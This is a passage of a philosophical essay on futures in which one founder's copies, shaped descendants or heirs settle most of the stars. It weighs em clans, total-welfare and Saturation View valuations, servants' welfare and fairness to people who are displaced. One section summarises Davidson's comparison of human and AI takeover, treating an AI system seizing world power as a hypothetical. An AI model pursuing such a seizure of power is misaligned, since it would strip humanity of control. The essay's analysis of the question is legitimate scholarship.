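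Storing the original accurately is the easy part. Computers can compare redundant copies of a file and correct any errors, as Shulman notes on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. Suppose each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping between checks. With three copies and a majority vote, the computer loses the bit only if at least two copies flip, which happens about three times in a trillion. With five copies, the chance is about one in 10^17.

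However, error correction protects only the recording. A running mind changes because it learns, and deleting it deletes what it has learned. Hanson made this objection in his Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*. Copies that adapt to different jobs will diverge and may be hard to merge again. A single version that does every job adequately may do each one worse than a specialist. He also doubts that values can easily be separated from the rest of a mind. He thinks property rights and contracts would achieve most of what Shulman wants, since an em can agree to the terms of its life before anyone copies it.

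Hanson's objection is strong for a clan that has to compete for wages but weaker for an endowment that can afford an inefficient trustee. However, relying on a trustee who never learns would be no better than relying on written rules, as Stephen Girard did, for identifying which of the founder's instructions had become harmful.

In nature, clones seem to cooperate when they have something to gain by it. The daughter in Rogers's example had to gain at least twice what her mother gave up, but for a clone any gain above the cost is enough. Some aphids, which reproduce by cloning for much of the year, produce soldiers that never breed and die defending the colony. Nine-banded armadillos usually give birth to identical quadruplets, but biologists have found little sign that the four help one another. Armadillos forage alone and have few chances to help.

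Clones also need a way to recognise impostors. In one species of aphid, individuals that move into another clone's colony do less to defend it and mature faster. Ems would face a similar danger if a rival stole a copy of a clan member and changed its loyalties.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) drops the assumption of exact copying. In its model, AI programs design their own successors, which may have little in common with them, and humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. A line's long-run success depends on its average growth over many generations, so a line that quadruples in one generation and stays the same size in the next does as well as one that doubles twice. Programs don't necessarily become more successful over time. But if success has a ceiling and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing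 a "locked" copy of itself, the most successful programs that could have arisen end up dominating the population. Locking in a founder's values would therefore sustain a dynasty only if those values also win resources. The model leaves out communication between programs and any adjustment to rivals.

### Would the copy be the founder?

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that a map of the brain's wiring would capture a person. Chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine change how neurons behave without changing the connections between them. In 1986 scientists mapped the wiring of a worm with about 300 neurons, but they still know little about what most of its connections do. If mood and motivation depend on the chemistry, a copy of the wiring alone might have the founder's knowledge but not his temperament, and it might not want anything, including to carry out his plans.

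Mandelbaum leaves open the possibility of emulation. Hanson's definition includes the features of cells as well as their connections, so a sufficiently detailed scan could meet part of the objection. But the extra detail would require more data and a better understanding of biology, which could delay the technology well beyond 2064, the year by which one researcher gave it a 50% chance. Mandelbaum also takes seriously the theory that consciousness requires biological machinery. If that theory is true, no amount of detail would make an em conscious.

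The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that Hanson's whole analysis assumes ems are as human as we are, even though Hanson claims to leave that question open. In another Econlib post (2016), he noted that Hanson bases many of his predictions on the same argument, that ems will do what humans do in a given situation because they are copies of humans.

Whether ems are conscious matters more for some dynastic wishes than for others. Unconscious copies would not satisfy a founder who wants heirs to enjoy his fortune, or one who hopes to survive through his copies. For a founder who only wants his instructions followed, an unconscious copy that behaved as he would have might serve just as well.

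## A future filled with one founder's descendants

Suppose one person's descendants or copies came to occupy most of the stars that anyone can reach. How good that would be depends a great deal on who they are. Three versions cover most of the possibilities:

- free descendants, who live as they choose
- shaped descendants, whom the founder has designed to have some favoured trait, such as a love of chess or a habit of obedience
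- copies, who are nearly identical to the founder, like the members of Hanson's clans

Whether a future filled with one founder's descendants is bad depends on how much the founder decides about other people's lives and what happens to people outside the family. Descent from one person isn't a problem in itself. Family lines mix so thoroughly that all of us may share ancestors from a few thousand years ago, and hardly anyone thinks the world is worse for it.

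### Adding up welfare

The total view is the simplest way to judge these futures. The philosopher Elliott Thornley explains it by giving each person a number for how good their life is for them. The number is positive for a good life, negative for a bad one and zero for a life that is neither. The value of a population is the sum of these numbers.

On the total view, it doesn't matter whose descendants settle space. The founder's choices matter only if they change how many people live or how well they live. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a founder has 100 units of resources, that nobody can live on less than 1 unit, and that a person who gets r units has welfare √r − 1.

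| The founder's aim | Lives | Units each | Welfare each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many descendants as possible | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One heir with everything | 1 | 100 | 9 | 9 |
| The greatest total welfare | 25 | 4 | 1 | 25 |

A founder who cares only about the number of descendants produces nothing of value here, while one who cares only about a single heir's comfort achieves about a third of the possible value. Descendants who were free to decide how many children to have would probably end up somewhere between these extremes.

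A civilisation that can design minds could look for the one that gets the most welfare from each unit of resources, then copy it. The founder's own mind is unlikely to be that one. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* that a few ways of using resources are probably many times better than the rest. They cite a survey in which more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about minds nobody has built. But if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, and the best possible mind would get 100 times as much welfare from a star as the founder would, a universe filled with copies of the founder would contain 1% of the welfare it could.

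Copies may also not be happy with only each other for company. One commenter on MacAskill's work pointed out that good relationships may require people who differ from one another. If so, the best thing to copy would be a whole community.

### The Saturation View

Some people would consider a universe of identical lives a terrible waste, even if everyone in it were blissful. MacAskill builds a theory on that reaction in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that came out of his work with Christian Tarsney. He begins by comparing two worlds of the same size. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, and almost no two of those lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

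Most theories imply that Homogeneity is better, because they accept two principles. Pareto is the principle that a world improves if some of its people become better off and none become worse off. Anonymity is the principle that two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. If everyone in Variety rose to the level of its best-off person, the world would improve, by Pareto. It would then have the same welfare levels as Homogeneity, so by Anonymity the two would be equally good. Homogeneity is therefore better than the original Variety. MacAskill rejects that conclusion, so he keeps the two principles only for comparisons in which the kinds of life stay the same.

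His alternative treats every possible kind of experience or life as a point on a landscape, with similar kinds close together and a light over each point. Each actual life sends current, in proportion to its welfare, to the lights over its own point and the points nearby. More current makes a light brighter, but by less and less, and each light has a maximum brightness that it can approach but never reach. The value of a world is the total brightness of the lights, minus a matching total for bad lives. A second copy of a happy life is worth almost as much as the first, but after enough copies, another adds almost nothing because they all feed the same few lights.

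The draft includes a toy version with a three-by-three grid of squares. The eight outer squares represent kinds of good life, and the middle one represents lives barely worth living. A good life divides its welfare equally among its own square and every square that touches it, including diagonally. A square that receives x has a brightness of x/(x+1), so its brightness is 1/2 when it receives 1 and 3/4 when it receives 3.

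If a founder whose kind of life sits in the middle of one side makes 1,000 copies with a welfare of 15 each, their 15,000 units reach only six of the nine squares, and each of those six gets 2,500. Eight people with a welfare of 12 each, one for each kind of good life, reach all nine squares, which get 7, 12 or 20 units each.

| World | Total welfare | Value on the nine-square grid |
|---|---|---|
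| 8 copies | 120 | 5.71 |
| 1,000 copies | 15,000 | just under 6 |
| 8 different people | 96 | 8.14 |
| 1,000 copies and 3 different people from the opposite side | 15,036 | 8.55 |

The eight different people beat the thousand copies, although each is worse off than a copy and the copies have more than 150 times the total welfare. Adding more copies would not change this, because copies can never light more than six squares.

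The grid makes copies look better than the full theory does, because MacAskill expects one kind of life to reach only a tiny part of the landscape. He guesses that lighting nearly all of it would take trillions of trillions of kinds. But the grid also makes diminishing returns set in much too early. MacAskill suggests that copies should count almost in full until there are enormous numbers of them. As an example, he supposes that getting halfway to the maximum takes about 10^36 copies.

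With that halfway number, the size of the clan matters a lot. Keeping one member at every reachable star for a trillion years takes about 10^32 lives. That is a ten-thousandth of the halfway number, so the clan would have almost exactly the same value on the Saturation View as on the total view. With ten billion copies around every star, the clan would have 10^42 members. If brightness follows the same curve as in the grid, the first 10^38 would supply 99% of all the value that copies of this founder could ever add, and the other 99.99% of the clan would add almost nothing. So whether this theory condemns a universe of copies depends on a number nobody knows.

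Descendants shaped by a founder can be nearly as varied as free ones if the founder cares about only a few traits. If the founder only wants them to play chess, for example, they can still be sailors or nuns. A founder who insists on obedience, or on one religion and one way of life, allows much less variety.

Free descendants would probably be the most varied, but MacAskill doubts that freedom guarantees variety. In a follow-up also titled *The Saturation View*, he suggests that people who all look for the best life for themselves may settle on the same one. Each might prefer a more varied world but have no reason to be the one who lives differently. He adds that even a wide variety of lives that all began with humans might cover only a small part of what is possible.

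A founder could get around this by commissioning variety, with one planet of monks and another of jazz musicians. This would score well on the Saturation View, which doesn't depend on who chose the lives. The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to this feature, arguing that variety is valuable because people discover for themselves what is worth caring about, which no planner can do for them. On that view, the planet of monks is worth much less if its people never had a chance to be anything else.

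### Who benefits from variety?

Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes somebody's life worse and nobody's better. MacAskill replied that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that anyone who sees intrinsic value in art or wild nature has to reject strict Pareto too. He added that few people would choose to repeat the single best moment of their own lives forever, even if they could never get bored.

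The comparison with a single life is persuasive only if it carries over to many lives. A person experiences the whole of their own varied life, but nobody experiences all the lives in a varied universe. MacAskill thinks the boundaries between people may not matter so much morally, and suggests poetically that perhaps we are all living one life. *The Reified Referent*, an essay that develops Thornley's objection, replies that valuing a pattern that perhaps nobody experiences tacitly assumes an imaginary person who does.

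A reader of Forethought's newsletter questioned MacAskill's hard ceiling on brightness, since a logarithm would also make each copy worth less than the last. If each square's brightness were ln(1+x), the eight different people would be worth about 21.6, and just 15 copies with a welfare of 15 would be worth 21.9. Without a ceiling, enough copies would always be worth more than the different people, as on the total view, though it might take an enormous number.

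MacAskill defends a limit on value by arguing that there are only so many kinds of life to bring about. That doesn't explain why the value of each kind should have a maximum. For that he relies on the intuition that no number of copies of one life, however happy, could be better than a rich and varied world. Someone who doesn't share this intuition has no reason to accept the maximum.

The ceiling is also a problem if the universe is infinite. Every kind of life might then already exist infinitely many times and contribute its maximum value, so nothing a founder did would make any difference. MacAskill admits that we may well live in such a universe. He leans towards a version of the theory in which an extra good life still makes the world infinitesimally better.

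### A factor of ten or a thousand

Paul Christiano guesses that a future shaped by other people's long-term values would be perhaps ten times less valuable to him than one shaped by his own, and probably not a thousand times less. Part of his reasoning, in *Why might the future be good?*, is that wanting people with some property X to flourish isn't so different from wanting people to flourish, if X has no moral significance. If X is a love of chess, for example, a founder who fills the stars with happy chess players has filled them with happy people, which loses almost no value on the total view.

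The argument works if the founder's requirements for descendants take few resources and the founder wants those people to flourish. If the founder insists that every descendant live on a country estate that uses ten times the resources a happy life needs, only a tenth as many people can live, and nine-tenths of the value is lost. If the founder wants chess players to exist but doesn't care whether they are happy, all of the value could be lost.

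Christiano thinks self-interested people are unlikely to create as many new people as they could, or to ensure that each new generation has a nature suited to a happy life. The result might be a future full of machines that experience nothing, or minds that crave survival and feel no joy. He suspects that explicit altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. His optimism also rests on his impression that people rarely want to spend much of civilisation's resources on themselves, but a founder who takes most of the stars is plainly an exception.

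Moorhouse and MacAskill are less confident that favouritism is harmless. In *No Easy Eutopia* they give extinction a value of 0 and the best future that could realistically happen a value of 1, and call a future mostly great if it scores above 0.5. They argue that few futures would, because a single mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent one. Their simplest model multiplies factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth is worth only about 0.07. They give the example of a future of happy, free clones, which could fall far short because it lacks diversity. If five factors each fall at random between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03.

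Nobody knows whether the factors multiply. If they add instead, the founder of the happy clones has lost very little. On the total view, Christiano is right that a love of chess makes no difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that a founder may be wrong about which traits make no difference, and that contented descendants would never notice the mistake.

The two sides disagree less about the numbers than about the arguments. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. According to Forethought, the considerations in *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%, which still means a future worth only a tenth to a twentieth of what it could be. But he and Christiano are both estimating the value of humanity's future as a whole, and both expect bargaining between people with different values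 to help. Someone who owned everything would have nobody to bargain with, and Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentrated power among the main obstacles to a good outcome.

Suppose one founder in ten would create the best possible future, and each of the other nine would create one worth a thousandth as much. The average would be about a tenth of the best possible value, even though most founders would lose 99.9% of it. If these ten founders each held a tenth of the stars, then on the total view the future would be certain to have about a tenth of the best possible value. If one of them, chosen at random, held everything, there would be a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of losing 99.9% of its value.

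Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of their early readers expected a dictator to work out what is truly good and then do it. Some dictators might, but a ruler with excellent advisers can still ignore them, and politicians today mostly choose advisers who already share their outlook.

### Heirs and servants

Self-interest gives people a reason to improve their own lives but little reason to create good lives for others. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that it could lead people to create bad lives, such as those of digital servants, if that were useful to them. A founder who wants to provide for heirs has a reason to make the heirs' lives good, but may not care about the people, or conscious programs, who work for them, and a large estate could have many more servants than heirs. If one heir has a welfare of 10 and 100 servants have −0.2 each, the household's total is −10, although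 each servant's life is only slightly worse than nothing.

Some theories give much more weight to a small share of misery in such a future. Suppose a theory limits how much value good lives can add, sets an equal limit on how much bad lives can subtract, and counts the two separately. Suppose also that a hundred billion very happy people around one star are enough to reach half the limit for good lives. An equal quantity of misery around one star would then reach half the limit for bad lives. Even if a founder gave wonderful lives to heirs at every other reachable star, one star system of wretched servants would cancel half the value of the whole future.

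The Saturation View, at least in its default form, also counts good and bad lives separately, but it has the opposite problem when there are many servants. On the nine-square grid, 100 identical servants with a welfare of −15 lower the world's value by almost 6. Having 1,000 of them lowers it by only 0.02 more, because bad lives saturate just as good ones do. MacAskill calls this "cheap suffering", and he thinks the difficulty of handling very bad worlds is the strongest argument against his theory.

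He could instead let suffering add up without limit, but then a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh any amount of good, which is the kind of conclusion he designed the theory to avoid. If he keeps a floor, he can soften the problem by setting it so low that only astronomical numbers of near-identical servants would come close to it. The problem remains in principle, and a founder with a galaxy of copied servants is one of the few people who might have that many.

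### The character of someone who gets that far

How a founder treats heirs and servants depends on the founder's character, and people who get control of everything may not be typical. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares a person who uses AI to seize power over the world with an AI system that seizes it, and leans towards thinking the person would be worse.

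Most people like ordinary things such as games, love and friendship, which counts in favour of a human ruler. But Davidson points out that people vary enormously in kindness, and that those willing to seize power are more likely to have the traits psychologists call the dark triad, which are narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy. Some might hurt people out of sadism or revenge. Davidson also expects human rulers to make very serious mistakes, for example in responding to threats, though a ruler who took good advice might avoid them.

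Davidson replies to part of his own argument. People with these traits often behave badly because they gain from it. A ruler who is secure in power and has more wealth than anyone could use has little to gain from cheating or frightening people, and might behave better than on the way up. This is plausible for cruelty that serves a purpose, but it doesn't reassure us about a ruler who enjoys cruelty, since abundance would make cruelty easier.

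Davidson's argument may not apply to every founder, because someone could end up with most of the stars without seizing power from anyone. In Hanson's race for unclaimed stars, the fastest travelers win, and they might be patient or obsessive without being especially cruel. Founders who grow rich by investing might also tend to be patient.

How long the founder's character matters also depends on the kind of descendant. Free descendants have other ancestors too, so after several generations they would be little more like the founder than anyone else is. Shaped descendants would keep the traits the founder chose, which might be kinder than the founder's own. Each copy would start out with the founder's whole character, including any cruelty.

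### Claims against the founder

A descendant whom the founder designed to love chess might resent having been designed that way. But this complaint faces the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons*. If the founder had chosen differently, a different person would have existed. So as long as the chess player's life is worth living, the founder hasn't made that person worse off.

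The non-identity problem does not excuse what the founder does to descendants once they exist. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers the possibility that owning a being with moral status is wrong in itself, even if that being enjoys its life and wants to do its work. If so, a founder who designs contented servants wrongs them by owning them, even if they would not otherwise have existed.

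Obedience is a more troubling trait to design than a love of chess, because a chess player can always take up something else. If the founder designs people never to want to disobey, they will not complain, so their silence does not show that they are treated well. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups protested and organised. That remedy fails if the founder can choose what the next generation will object to. Free descendants may also have complaints, such as inheriting less than their cousins, but they can pursue them.

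If a founder accepts the terms of a copy's life before anyone makes the copy, as Hanson proposes, the copy will be in the unusual position of remembering that it consented. But the founder may have pictured only the owner's life, without really considering the workers'. If there will be one owner and 99 workers, the founder should accept the terms only if they would still seem acceptable with a 1% chance of waking up as the owner.

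### The people displaced

On the total view, a person's claim to a place among the stars matters only for its effect on welfare. If a founder's billion descendants replace a billion equally happy people from other families who would otherwise have been born, total welfare is the same. It falls only if the dynasty makes existing people miserable or cuts their lives short. That may happen at the edge of an expanding family's territory, as it did when farmers took hunter-gatherers' land.

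Many people would say that the dynasty has taken more than its share even if it never harms anybody. If the reachable stars were divided equally among about eight billion people, each person would get more than a trillion, and a founder who occupies every star has taken all of those shares. The objection applies to free descendants, shaped descendants and copies, because it concerns how the family got the stars and not how its members live.

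A rule that gives unclaimed stars to whoever arrives first would favour people who are unusually willing and able to grab them. If the stars were divided equally instead, many people would have no use for a trillion of them, and a founder could end up with nearly everything through voluntary sales. The sellers would have little to complain about, but their great-grandchildren might, because they would have had no say in the sales.

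A dynasty could make room for other people while giving up very little. A founder with 10^22 stars could leave a million of them to every person now alive and lose less than a millionth of the total. That would still be far from an equal share, but nobody would have to leave home, and each family could grow for centuries. A founder whose wish for descendants never weakens has no reason of their own to do even this, so other people would have to insist on it while they still had the power to.

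Under the Saturation View, other people have a reason besides fairness to insist on a place in the future. On the nine-square grid, adding three different people to the world of 1,000 copies adds about nine times as much value as the last 992 copies did.
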